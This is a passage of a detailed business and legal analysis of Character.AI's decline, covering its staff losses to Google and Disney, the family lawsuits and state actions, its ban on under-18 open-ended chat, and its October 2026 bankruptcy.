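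Siegler argues that Google "gutted the company". He also thinks that losing its best people made it harder for Character.AI to deal with the harm some users suffered, though he concedes that the problems began before the deal.

### Did the deal help the company?

The deal gave Character.AI money it badly needed. The company spent about $97 million on compute in the first seven months of 2024, assuming it spent at its average rate for the year, while subscriptions brought in only about $0.6 million that January. It had raised $150 million in March 2023 and had been paying for staff and computing since. Without the deal, it would probably have had to find another large investment or a buyer within months.

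The company presented the deal as a chance to focus on its product, and the business improved afterwards. In early 2024, compute cost about $13 million a month more than the company earned. By August 2026, the gap was less than $2 million a month. All of the advertising revenue and probably most of the subscription growth came after the founders left.

Not all of this was due to Google's deal. Better open-weight models and cheaper GPUs would have been available anyway, and the founders might also have introduced advertising. Still, Siegler's description fits the research team better than the business, which earned several times as much in 2026 as it had under Shazeer.

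### Why employees kept leaving

Character.AI kept losing staff after the Google deal, partly because many doubted that the company would survive. Some also disliked what the app was becoming. According to TBPN Digest, the company had taken romantic chatbots off its homepage for a while before the deal, but by October 2024 it was recommending sexualised characters again.

By the autumn of 2026, the company said morale was extremely low and its staff were close to leaving en masse, according to *Character.AI绝大部分员工有望被迪士尼雇佣，前三年总计可获 1.8 亿美元薪酬* (Yang, 2026), a DoNews article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The company had a reason to stress this because it wanted the judge to approve its agreement with Disney, which looks better as a way to help unhappy staff than as a competitor hiring them away from a working business.

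The headcount suggests a slower decline. If the 2024 press reports were right, about 100 people stayed after the Google deal. The company still had 86 full-time employees at the end of September 2026. Either it replaced many of those who quit, or fewer people quit than its description implies. It may also have grown and then shrunk in between.

### What Disney took

Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in 2025 over Disney's copyrighted characters. A year later, it hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first company-wide chief technology officer. Campbell (2026) reported the appointment for Engadget on 18 September 2026 in *Disney hires ex-CEO of AI company it accused of copyright infringement*. Anand officially started on 2 October, ten days before the bankruptcy filing, according to *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026).

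Most of the staff accepted jobs at Disney. Disney agreed to offer jobs to at least 60 of them, and the "vast majority" of those who got an offer accepted, according to a court document cited in *Disney хоче найняти більшість працівників збанкрутілого стартапу Character.AI* (Syzov, 2026). The company told the court on 13 October that 66 people had accepted.

That left 18 employees on the payroll, Rijo reported. Subtracting 66 from 86 gives 20, but the 86 is from the end of September and the 18 is from two weeks later, so two others may have left in between. Six of the 18 worked on platform safety. The company expected only eight of the 18 to stay until the end of the case.

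Character.AI could not have matched Disney's pay. Lang put Disney's budget at about $180 million over three years for the 66 recruits, or roughly $900,000 per person per year. In 2026, Character.AI spent on pay and benefits at a rate of about $30 million a year for its entire staff, or at most about $350,000 per person if it never had fewer than 86 employees. The comparison is rough because Disney's total may include shares or bonuses that Character.AI's does not. Yang also reported $30 million in retention awards, some due one and two years after the deal closes, and counted them on top of the $180 million, but Lang's wording suggests that the $180 million already covers retention.

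Disney planned to spend $180 million on the staff, about nine times the $20 million it offered for a licence to the technology. This shows that Disney valued the staff more than the technology. The $180 million pays for future work at Disney, so it is not part of the price of the company, and none of it goes to Character.AI's creditors.

### How the app kept running

Eighteen people could hardly run an app with about 12 million monthly users alone. Character.AI had prepared for this by signing a transition services agreement with Disney on 18 September, the day the news about Anand came out. Under such an agreement, one company works for another for a limited time while staff or assets change hands. Former Character.AI employees who now worked for Disney helped keep the app online.

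This made the company dependent on the bidder that had hired its staff. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* says the agreement came with a second one on exclusivity and prepayment. Exclusivity agreements usually stop a seller from negotiating with anyone else for a time. Rijo reported that Disney paid $7.5 million of its $20 million before the bankruptcy, and this was probably the prepayment. It would have covered less than a month of losses at August's rate.

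If Disney won the auction, the company planned to ask the judge to approve the licence and the services as "a single, interrelated, and integrated transaction". State attorneys general objected that the sale process favoured Disney, but the judge let it go ahead, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026), an article in the Swedish business outlet Realtid.

The objection had some merit, because anyone who wanted to run the app would have to hire a new team or get help from Disney, which already had the people who knew how the technology worked. But the missing staff did not make the app unsellable, since Smirks and Pangs Acquisition later bid more than $32 million for it.

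### Did the departures cause the failure?

The order of events helps to separate the effects of the two deals.

| Date | Departure or deal | State of the business |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google hires the founders and some researchers | Compute averages $13.8 million a month; monthly subscription revenue was $0.6 million in January |
| August 2025 | None reported | The company hires a bank to look for a buyer or investor |
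| August 2026 | None reported | The bank's engagement ends without a deal; the company loses $8–9 million that month |
| 18 September 2026 | News breaks that Disney has hired Anand; the services agreement takes effect | The company has been negotiating with Disney and one other party |
| 2–13 October 2026 | Anand starts at Disney; 66 employees accept jobs there | The company files for bankruptcy on 12 October |

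Disney's hiring was part of how the company wound down. It came after the losses and the failed search for a buyer, so it cannot explain either. In September, a committee of independent directors compared Disney's proposal with the other party's and considered, among other things, whether Character.AI could still operate safely after a deal, Rijo reported. The directors therefore knew that a deal might leave the company short of people to run the app.

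Character.AI's failure led its staff to accept Disney's offers, and their departure left it little chance of recovering as an independent company. Even a new investor would have had to rebuild most of the workforce.

Google's deal is more likely to be a cause, because it came two years before the bankruptcy and changed who owned the company and what it could build. But the company was already losing a lot of money when the founders left, and Adams told the court that it had always struggled to make a profit. The deal probably postponed the crisis by providing cash, but also made it less likely that anyone would invest when that cash ran low.

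Employees who resigned between the two deals did so partly because the company's troubles made them doubt its future. Their departures may have worsened those troubles by leaving fewer people to improve the app and increase revenue. The resignations also reduced payroll, but at about $2.5 million a month in 2026, it was too small for any further cuts to close the gap.

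## What did the lawsuits and investigations cost?

Character.AI has not published what it paid its lawyers or the families who sued it. Its accounts show only that legal costs of all kinds made up at most about half of the $8–9 million it lost in August 2026. It had been losing more than that each month before anyone sued.

### The main cases

| Date | Who acted | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
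| October 2024 | Megan Garcia, in Florida | Wrongful death of her son | A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025; settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families | Unsafe product, deceptive marketing | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| September 2025 | Three families in Colorado and New York | A suicide, a suicide attempt and sexual content | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
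| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission | None; a study of seven companies | The company had to answer questions |
| September 2025 | Disney | Use of its characters without permission | The company removed the characters |
| January 2026 | Kentucky's attorney general | Harm to children, misleading safety claims, privacy | Unresolved at the bankruptcy filing |
| May 2026 | Pennsylvania's medical board | A chatbot posing as a doctor | Unresolved at the bankruptcy filing |

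### Megan Garcia's case

Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the app. That October, she sued the company, its two founders and Google. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) accused the company of designing chatbots to seem human and keep children engaged. She said one chatbot had acted as her son's romantic partner and presented itself as a psychotherapist.

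The company said it was heartbroken by the death. When Garcia sued, it announced new safety measures, including a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. In court it argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. FIRE, a US free-speech group, wrote in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

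Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product, as long as her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The product ruling was dangerous for the company because American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it was not careless, and other families could use the same argument.

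FIRE called the judge's free-speech analysis cursory, while Garcia's lawyer Meetali Jain praised the opinion as "thoughtful and nuanced" in Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. The center advises Garcia's legal team, as its *Litigation Case Study* discloses, so it is not neutral either.

At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would justify a lawsuit, so Conway did not decide whether the company was responsible for Sewell's death. Her ruling was still expensive because, as FIRE points out, a defendant who loses such a motion has no automatic right to appeal immediately. Unless the company settled, it faced months of handing over documents, questioning witnesses and preparing for a trial.

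### The other families

Two Texas families sued in December 2024. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) named the company, its founders, Google and its parent, Alphabet. The families sought damages and a court order to take the app offline until the company had fixed the app's dangers. Such an order would have cut off all the company's revenue.

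The company tried to move at least one family's dispute into arbitration, a private process without a jury. A mother who testified to the Senate under the name Doe (2025) said the company was fighting to keep her lawsuit "out of public view." She also said it relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. The company told the technology site Ars Technica that it had never offered her $100 or argued that its liability in her case was limited to that amount.

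Three more families sued in federal court in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. One of the Colorado cases concerned a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) quotes a complaint alleging that the app's programmers "walked away a billion dollars richer", an apparent reference to the Google deal.

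That deal helps explain why the families sued Google and the founders as well as Character.AI. Character.AI was using up its cash, but Google could pay almost any judgment, and the founders had become rich. Google denied that it had designed or managed the app.

On 7 January 2026, court documents showed that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle the families' cases, Law360 reported. They included claims over the suicides of two teenagers. Because the cases settled, no court tested the families' evidence or the company's defence at trial.

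### Kentucky, Pennsylvania and the federal inquiry

Kentucky sued the next day. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and its founders, but not Google. The state accuses them of exposing children to dangerous chatbots, misleading the public about safety and breaking privacy law.

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania opened a much narrower case, alleging that one character had claimed to be a licensed medical doctor. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Notice to Defend* (2026) shows that the department acted for the State Board of Medicine, which explains why some accounts describe Kentucky's attorney general as the only attorney general to have sued. Character.AI's chats carried a notice that the character was not a real person and that users should treat its words as fiction, so the company could argue that the character's claims were obviously fictional. The board's allegation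 implies that such a notice does not excuse a chatbot that tells a user it has a medical licence.

Dozens of other states could still sue. Bot Mutiny reported that several began investigating after a 2024 wrongful death suit whose description matches Garcia's. Their investigators found possible violations involving sexual and violent content, self-harm, weak age checks, fake professionals and privacy. The states then negotiated with the company over remedies but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. This account comes from the states' notice to the bankruptcy court, which included no response from the company.

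In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots, made money from them and limited harm to children. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It could not fine Character.AI through the study, but it could use what it learned to open an enforcement case later.

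### Disney's letter

In September 2025, Disney's lawyers sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over chatbots based on Disney characters. They objected mainly to the unlicensed copying, but also said that reports of harmful conversations between such chatbots and children could damage Disney's brand.

Character.AI removed the characters Disney had complained about. It said users had created them and that it took content down when rights holders asked. The removal itself probably cost little, but famous characters were part of the app's appeal, and other studios could make the same demand. There is no public figure for the users or revenue lost.

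Disney became the company's first bidder a year later, a reversal that The A.V. Club's *Disney bidding on scraps of bankrupt AI company* noted. The company's proposed order for a sale to Disney would have approved "releases" and "waivers" as part of the deal, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. Those could include Disney's copyright claims, but the notice's summary does not identify which claims each side would give up.

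### Lawyers' fees

Koebler describes the company's legal costs as enormous, but the published accounts of the chief executive's declaration give no amount. For more than a year, the company was defending lawsuits in several federal courts while answering state investigators and the Federal Trade Commission. It may also have paid for the founders' lawyers, because companies often promise to cover the legal costs of directors and officers sued over their work.

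The company spent about $4–5 million in August 2026 on everything other than compute and staff, which is the only known upper limit on its legal bill. Legal fees were only part of that spending, so they were probably well below $4 million a month.

Insurance may have reduced these costs further. Liability policies often pay for a company's defence as well as for settlements. In many policies, both count toward the same limit, so money spent on lawyers reduces the coverage left for settlements.

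The bankruptcy added more fees for lawyers, investment bankers and the firm that manages the creditors' claims. These will be easier to trace because the main advisers must submit their fees to the judge for approval. They also leave less for ordinary creditors, because the estate pays the costs of running the bankruptcy first.

### Settlements

The parties kept the family settlement amounts confidential. Even the totals would not show how much Character.AI paid, because Google was part of the agreement and may have contributed a large share, and insurers covered some of Character.AI's portion.

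The list of Character.AI's largest creditors is weak evidence of what it still owed families. Google's claim of just over $4 million was the largest with a known amount, so any fixed sum the company still owed a family without collateral should have been smaller. The list doesn't show settlements the company had already paid.

Some payments could have come late, because settlements involving children often need a judge's approval, which can take months after the two sides agree. Payments made after mid-July 2026 might be challenged, because bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover some payments made to creditors in the 90 days before the filing. A family paid in the spring would normally be safe from this.

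### Compliance work

Character.AI also spent money trying to make the app safer and satisfy regulators. It built a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers, gave parents information about their children's use, and developed systems to detect dangerous content. It later barred minors from open-ended chat, which affected both revenue and costs.

No total for the safety work is public, partly because its costs were spread across the company's accounts. Engineers and moderators were on the payroll, and software that checked messages for dangerous content added to the compute bill. Outside firms supplied other safety services. Rijo reported that the company counted some of these firms among the essential suppliers to which it wanted to pay up to $2.5 million of old debts. That limit also covered hosting and data storage, so it doesn't show how much the company spent on safety each year.

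The six safety workers left on the payroll in October would cost no more than about $175,000 a month at the company's average pay, which was at most about $350,000 a year. The safety team may have been several times larger before Disney hired most of the staff, but even 20 people at that rate would have cost less than $600,000 a month, a small part of the August loss.

Any chatbot company with millions of young users would need moderators and some way to respond to people in distress, so the legal cost is only what Character.AI spent beyond that. Its accounts do not separate the legal cost from this ordinary spending.

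### Fear of future judgments

An investor or buyer also has to consider claims that may cost nothing or more than the company is worth. No figure exists for this uncertainty, but Kentucky's case shows how large it was.

Kentucky's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. Bot Mutiny reported that, according to the state's complaint, the company's records showed more than 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18 by March 2025. Kentucky has about 1.3% of the US population, so its share would be about 28,000 accounts. If a court counted each one as a wilful violation and imposed the maximum, the penalty would be about $56 million, more than the two winning bids combined.

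A penalty that large was unlikely. The state would have to prove its case, and judges usually have wide discretion over the amount. They could also count violations differently, making the total far smaller or even larger. But a buyer doing this calculation in 2026 also had to consider that many states besides Kentucky were investigating the same conduct.

The family settlements probably gave buyers only limited reassurance, because they did not stop others from suing. Kentucky sued a day later. Rijo reported that the company's banker later told the court that legal risk had put off potential buyers.

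### Did legal costs make the business unprofitable?

Character.AI told the court that possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had contributed to its cash shortage. That is plausible, but the losses began earlier. In early 2024, months before Garcia sued, the company was spending about $13 million a month more on compute alone than it earned.

The August 2026 figures support the same conclusion, since compute and payroll alone would have left the company with a loss of about $4.2 million that month.

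Direct legal costs were at most the remaining $4–5 million of the loss, not counting any safety work included in compute or payroll. If half of that $4–5 million was legal spending, lawsuits and investigations accounted for about a quarter of the loss. The company has not published a breakdown, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Avoiding those costs could still have given the company more time. Character.AI had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed, which would last seven months at a loss of $8.5 million a month, or 14 months at a loss of $4.2 million. Both estimates leave out its debts. Even with 14 months, the company would have needed new money or a buyer.

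The evidence supports the chief executive's admission that the company had always struggled to make a profit. Legal costs added to its losses. Their larger effect may have been to discourage the people who could have covered those losses, an effect that the monthly accounts cannot measure.

### What happens to the claims in bankruptcy

Bankruptcy automatically pauses private lawsuits, which keeps the first person to win a judgment from taking all the money. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a judge halted a lawsuit against the AI voice company Lovo just before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. Lovo had listed only $17,788 in liabilities, which apparently included little for the actors' claims.

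The pause normally protects only the bankrupt company. People with unsettled claims can generally keep suing other defendants, such as Google or the founders, unless the bankruptcy court extends the protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in the Purdue Pharma case in 2024 that a reorganisation plan cannot release claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. Shazeer and De Freitas therefore cannot easily use Character.AI's bankruptcy to escape Kentucky's lawsuit.

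States have more freedom than private plaintiffs to continue their cases during the bankruptcy. Kentucky can keep suing to enforce its consumer protection laws and ask a judge to order changes to the app. A court may also decide how much the company owes in penalties, but the state cannot collect that money outside the bankruptcy. Pennsylvania can likewise continue to seek an order stopping chatbots from claiming to be doctors.

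Courts may have to decide how far this freedom extends. The genetic testing company 23andMe, renamed Chrome Holding, completed a Chapter 11 plan, and California sought money from it in state court. Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm, reported that the bankruptcy court made California drop its claims for money against the company. One concern was that similar cases could otherwise follow in up to 42 more courts. The ruling came after a judge had approved the plan, so it does not settle what Kentucky may do before that stage of a case.

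A person with an unsettled claim becomes a creditor and must file a form stating what the company owes. If the company objects, a court must decide the claim or estimate its value. Claimants can have lawsuits over deaths and injuries tried in an ordinary federal court, because bankruptcy judges generally cannot decide how much these victims should receive.

A creditor who wins a claim may receive only part of it. Suppose $30 million remains for ordinary creditors after the estate has paid secured lenders and the costs of the case. If those creditors are owed $60 million, each gets 50 cents on the dollar, and another $60 million in judgments would reduce that to 25 cents. Suppliers and families therefore have an interest in how the court values each other's claims.

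In a Chapter 7 liquidation, penalties that punish a company rather than compensate someone for a loss rank below ordinary unsecured claims. Chapter 11 plans can be more flexible, but creditors may push for the same treatment. Kentucky could therefore collect little of any penalty it wins, even a large one.

Families may recover more if an insurance policy covers their claims and earlier cases have not used up its limit. Courts sometimes let a lawsuit continue so that the plaintiff can collect from the insurer, which leaves the bankrupt company's cash for other creditors.

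People who have not yet sued are in the weakest position. The company planned to tell users about the case through its blog and app rather than by email, so a family that discovers harm later could miss the deadline for claims without ever hearing about it.

That could also expose a buyer to lawsuits. General Motors sold its business through a bankruptcy in 2009, free of most old claims, without telling drivers about a defective ignition switch. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some of them sue the new company because they had not received proper notice. A former Character.AI user could try the same argument, but would have to show that the company knew enough about the danger to owe affected users more notice than a blog post.

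## What did barring teenagers from open-ended chat do to the business?

Character.AI probably lost some users and revenue when it barred under-18s from open-ended chat, but the ban cannot explain the company's losses. In August 2026 the company lost $8–9 million, even though it took in a record $5.3 million that month. The published figures do not show how large the ban's effect was, because they do not separate revenue by age and nobody reliably counted the underage users.

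### What teenagers lost and what they kept

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. These free-form conversations with characters were the main reason to use the app. Fortune (2025) reported that minors could chat for two hours a day at first, and that this limit would shrink until their access ended by 25 November.

The decision came a year after the first family sued. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said regulators and news reports had raised questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, told The New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment", according to Ars Technica's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

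The company let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with characters instead of having open-ended chats. They could still generate images and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. In the new Stories feature, a user chose the characters and a scenario, and the app wrote what happened. The Kentucky Attorney General objected that some of these stories depicted explicit relationships and violence.

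These features were a weak substitute for chat. The Verge reported in *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* that users had spent little time on anything but chat before the ban.

It is not clear how quickly the ban took effect or whether it applied everywhere. Rijo reported that Colin Adams, Anand's successor, told the bankruptcy court the company had spent several months restricting minors' access before ending it. In a January 2026 statement quoted by Legal Reader, a spokesperson said the ban covered under-18s "in the U.S." But eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, tells Australian parents and teenagers that under-18s lost open-ended chat on 25 November 2025, and doesn't mention that the ban was limited to the U.S. If the company enforced the ban less strictly abroad, it would have lost fewer users.

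### How the app judged a user's age

Until late 2025, Character.AI relied on the date of birth users entered at signup. To enforce the ban, it introduced age assurance, which estimates or verifies a user's age. It combined its own model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. EMARKETER reported that the company judged age partly by the type of character a user chose to talk to.

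Such a model can miss a teenager who behaves like an adult or mistakenly flag an adult who likes characters popular with teenagers. The flagged adult could presumably regain access through an outside check, which typically involves a selfie or an official document. Some would have refused, since people may not want to attach their legal name to intimate role play.

The company has not published the model's error rate, but even a low one would have affected many people. If 18 million of the company's 20 million users were adults and the model wrongly flagged 2% of them as minors, that would be 360,000 adults, roughly as many people as subscribed to the app in August 2026.

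The cost of age assurance is also unknown. Estimating age first and checking only doubtful cases would have kept it down. If each outside check cost $1, checking those 360,000 adults would cost $360,000, while checking all 20 million users would cost $20 million. Unless the company counted the work as compute or staff, any continuing cost in August 2026 was part of the roughly $4–5 million it spent on everything else.

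The checks did not keep every teenager out. Child safety advocates praised the ban when the company announced it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also reported questions about how the company would verify ages. According to Kentucky's complaint, researchers for the television programme 60 Minutes later got in by giving a false age. The programme aired on 7 December 2025, but the complaint does not date the test, which may have taken place before the ban took full effect.

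Ten months later, state attorneys general still said minors could get around the ban. They pointed out in a notice to the bankruptcy court that the ban applied only to users the company correctly identified as minors, Bot Mutiny reported.

### How many users were minors?

Anand said in October 2025 that less than 10% of about 20 million monthly users reported being under 18, or fewer than 2 million people. He also told The Verge that the company would not know the real number until it had run its age model. The company has not published the result.

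The share is almost the same in account records. According to the states' notice, people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, and 2.1 million of those, about 9.7%, had a declared age under 18. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) gives nearly the same totals, probably from the same records.

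The match offers limited reassurance because both shares depend on the ages users reported. Teenagers had good reason to claim to be adults, since Character.AI gave declared minors a more restrictive model even before the ban, and nobody checked dates of birth. The states concluded that the company had probably misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data.

The true share of users who were minors depends on how many minors lied about their age. If 10% of users declared themselves minors and half of all minors claimed to be adults, the true share was 20%. If three-quarters of minors claimed to be adults, it was 40%.

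Other features of the account records could push the estimate the other way. They cover accounts rather than people, so they include abandoned and duplicate accounts. They also cover only the United States, while the 20 million monthly users were worldwide.

Outside evidence does not settle what share of users were minors. Kentucky's attorney general said that "tens of thousands" of people in the state actively used the app, including thousands of minors, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). Those figures are consistent with a share of 10%, but also with a much larger one.

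The state's complaint also cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy group, in which 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The survey covered companion apps in general, so it doesn't show how many of Character.AI's users were teenagers.

### Usage and revenue before and after

SiliconANGLE expected about 10% of users to leave because of the ban. Later figures show a much larger drop, but most are hard to compare.

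| Measure | Before the ban | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | about 20 million (October 2025) | about 12 million (sworn declaration, October 2026) |
| Average time per active user | 75 minutes a day | 120 minutes a day |
| Website visits per month | about 184 million (November 2025) | none published |
| Monthly advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August 2026) |
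| Total monthly revenue | about $2.5 million (July 2025, estimate) | $5.3 million (August 2026) |

The count of website visits comes from the analytics firm Similarweb. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* quoted it in the week the ban took effect, so it is a useful baseline, but measuring the change would require a later count by the same method. The download estimates discussed earlier date from 2024, so they cannot show the change either.

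The ban was probably not the only reason Character.AI lost users. Its monthly users appear to have fallen by 8 million, four times the number of declared minors. The ban could explain the whole drop only if minors had made up 40% of users and the company had removed them all. Most of those minors would have claimed to be adults, and age checks were most likely to miss them.

The drop may also have started earlier. Character.AI had been citing the 20 million figure since early 2024, so it could have been out of date by October 2025. The Verge reported that the number of under-18 users had shrunk before the announcement and that some had moved to other platforms. The 12 million figure is undated, so it may predate the restrictions on minors.

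The figures for time spent raise another doubt. If both averages covered all monthly users, the 8 million who left would have spent only about 7.5 minutes a day on the app. That fits casual users better than the teenagers for whom the company thought a two-hour daily limit necessary.

The averages also conflict with an August 2025 press figure, cited in Kentucky's complaint, of more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month. Twenty million people chatting for 75 minutes a day would total 1.5 billion minutes in a single day. The daily average probably covered only people who opened the app that day, so multiplying it by the number of monthly users would not show how much chatting the ban removed.

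Revenue roughly doubled between July 2025 and August 2026, so any revenue lost to the ban was smaller than the gains from other sources. Without monthly figures for the winter, it is impossible to tell whether subscriptions dipped when teenagers lost access and recovered later.

### What else changed at the same time

Around the time of the ban, advertising grew and the company marketed subscriptions more heavily. Revenue per monthly user rose from about 12 cents in July 2025 to 44 cents in August 2026, if the user counts are right.

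Other changes could have driven adults away, such as tighter limits for free users, an unpopular new chat model and the removal of Disney's characters shortly before the ban. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company also introduced new safety measures in 2026, including stronger monitoring of conversations.

The compute bill doesn't isolate the ban's effect either. Fewer teenage chats may have helped reduce the bill in 2026, but the company was also moving to cheaper chips and open-weight models.

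### How much revenue could the ban have cost?

The accounts don't break down revenue by age, but they still put a limit on how much of the August loss the ban could have caused. To cover the $8–9 million loss, minors would have had to bring in more than one and a half times as much as all the remaining users combined. With 2 million minors, that is more than $4 each per month, about ten times the average for remaining users.

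Minors probably brought in much less than that. Some subscribed. Sewell Setzer, whose mother was the first to sue, paid $9.99 a month, according to Kentucky's complaint. But teenagers generally have less money than adults, and advertising was still a small business when the ban began. If minors had accounted for 10% of the company's peak revenue, losing them would have cost about $0.5 million a month.

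The amount is slightly higher if the $5.3 million earned in August 2026 is only the adult share of what the company could have earned. The table uses that assumption and also includes larger shares. The last column starts from a loss of $8.5 million and exaggerates the damage from the ban by assuming that minors would have cost nothing to serve.

| Minors' share of revenue without the ban | Monthly revenue lost | Monthly loss if the company had kept that revenue |
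|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 million | $7.9 million |
| 25% | $1.8 million | $6.7 million |
| 40% | $3.5 million | $5.0 million |
| 50% | $5.3 million | $3.2 million |

The 40% row is roughly the revenue the company would have lost if the ban had caused the entire drop of 8 million users and each had brought in the average 44 cents. Even then, Character.AI would have been losing about $5 million a month.

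Minors also cost money to serve. The average user cost about 58 cents a month in compute, so 2 million average users would have cost up to $1.2 million a month and brought in about $0.9 million. On those figures, removing minors slightly reduced the loss.

That result is uncertain. Teenagers may have chatted more than adults and paid less, which would make the saving larger. But some of the compute bill did not depend on the number of users, and teenagers who stayed for Stories or images still used computing power. The company also had to pay for age checks. The ban could therefore have directly reduced the August loss slightly or increased it moderately.

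### Slower growth and fewer future customers

The ban could also have hurt the company in ways that a single month's accounts do not show. Teenagers introduce their friends to apps, and users published many of the characters that kept other people interested. If teenagers had been especially active in publishing characters, adults would have found less to do on the app after the teenagers left. The company has not published figures on who created the characters or who invited new users.

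Character.AI also lost a chance to keep teenagers as customers when they became adults. If it had 2 million users aged 13 to 17, spread evenly by age, about 400,000 would turn 18 each year. If they subscribed at the 2.3% to 3.3% rate estimated for all users in 2026, each year's group would include roughly 9,000 to 13,000 subscribers, paying a total of about $90,000 to $130,000 a month at full price.

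Five such groups would bring in about half a million dollars a month, but only after five years and if nobody cancelled. Some former users could also come back at 18. Losing that revenue would matter to a company planning years ahead, but Character.AI had less than a year before it filed for bankruptcy.

EMARKETER thought the ban could also make it harder for advertisers to reach Gen Alpha, the generation born from about 2010 on. But some brands may have preferred an adult audience to one that included children having the kinds of conversations described in the lawsuits. Advertising revenue grew after the ban, though it might have grown faster if teenagers had stayed on the app.

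The ban's effect on investors is harder to judge. A startup that loses money has to persuade investors that it will grow, which is difficult when it is losing users. But the company was already looking for a buyer before it announced the ban, and according to published accounts of its banker's statement, he did not mention the loss of teenage users when he later explained why buyers had stayed away.

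### What keeping teenagers would have risked

Keeping minors in open-ended chat would have exposed the company to new claims every month. If minors accounted for 10% of revenue, they would have brought in about $7 million a year. The theoretical maximum penalty in Kentucky's case, about $56 million by the rough calculation in the previous section, equals eight years of that revenue. Even a tenth of that penalty would have equaled most of a year's revenue from minors, and many other states were investigating.

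The company might not have been able to keep its teenage users anyway. The day before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. It was only a proposal, but it gave investors another reason not to count on income from teenagers.

The ban could reduce future harm, but it did nothing about claims, such as Kentucky's, over past conduct. Potential buyers therefore saw a company that had given up part of its audience and still faced claims over how it had treated those users.

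A new owner could not easily reverse the ban. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the states listed nine conditions for any sale, including effective age checks. They also wanted limits on minors' open-ended chats, because the ban was voluntary and a buyer could otherwise lift it. A buyer who reopened chat to teenagers, for perhaps half a million dollars a month, could expect a fight with 40 attorneys general.

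## Why did it file in October 2026, and what did buyers pay?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with about $59.4 million in the bank, enough to cover roughly seven months of losses. By then it had been looking for a buyer or investor for more than a year, and its deal with Disney did not include the app. At auction in December, two buyers offered a combined $52 million or slightly more, about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation.

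### Why file with $59.4 million in the bank?

The cash figure comes from a court motion about the company's bank accounts, which Rijo read. About $5.4 million of the cash was in an account that collected subscription payments from Stripe. The total is consistent with the petition, in which the company put its assets at $50 million to $100 million. If both are right, the company valued its code, models, brand and other non-cash assets at no more than about $41 million.

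At August's loss of $8–9 million a month, the cash would have lasted until about May 2027. Rijo reported that Disney had paid the company $7.5 million before the filing. Some of the cash may have come from that payment, and without it the company would have had closer to six months of cash.

The company has not published the board's reasons for choosing October, but waiting would have risked leaving it without enough cash for the bankruptcy. A company in Chapter 11 has to pay lawyers and bankers, and Character.AI also had to keep the app online because users would otherwise leave. A company that files with no cash must either close at once or borrow, usually from a lender who insists on being repaid first. The sales are due to close on 31 December, 80 days after the petition. At August's rate, Character.AI would lose about $22 million by then, which it could cover from its own cash.

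Every month of delay would also have used up money that could go to creditors. Delaware law lets the creditors of an insolvent company sue its directors on the company's behalf if the directors breach their duties. Directors can keep a struggling business going if they honestly expect it to recover, but that expectation was harder to defend after a year-long search for funding had failed.

Bankruptcy also allowed a sale free of most of the legal claims that, according to the company's banker, had scared buyers away. The company could not have gotten such a sale by spending its cash.

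Character.AI probably chose the exact filing date more because of its deal with Disney than because of its bank balance. Most of the staff had agreed to move to Disney by 13 October, the day after the petition, and the two companies' licence agreement is also dated 13 October. The agreement originally required the deal to close by 17 December. Without those employees, Character.AI could not have kept running the business as before for its remaining seven months.

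### The search for a buyer or investor

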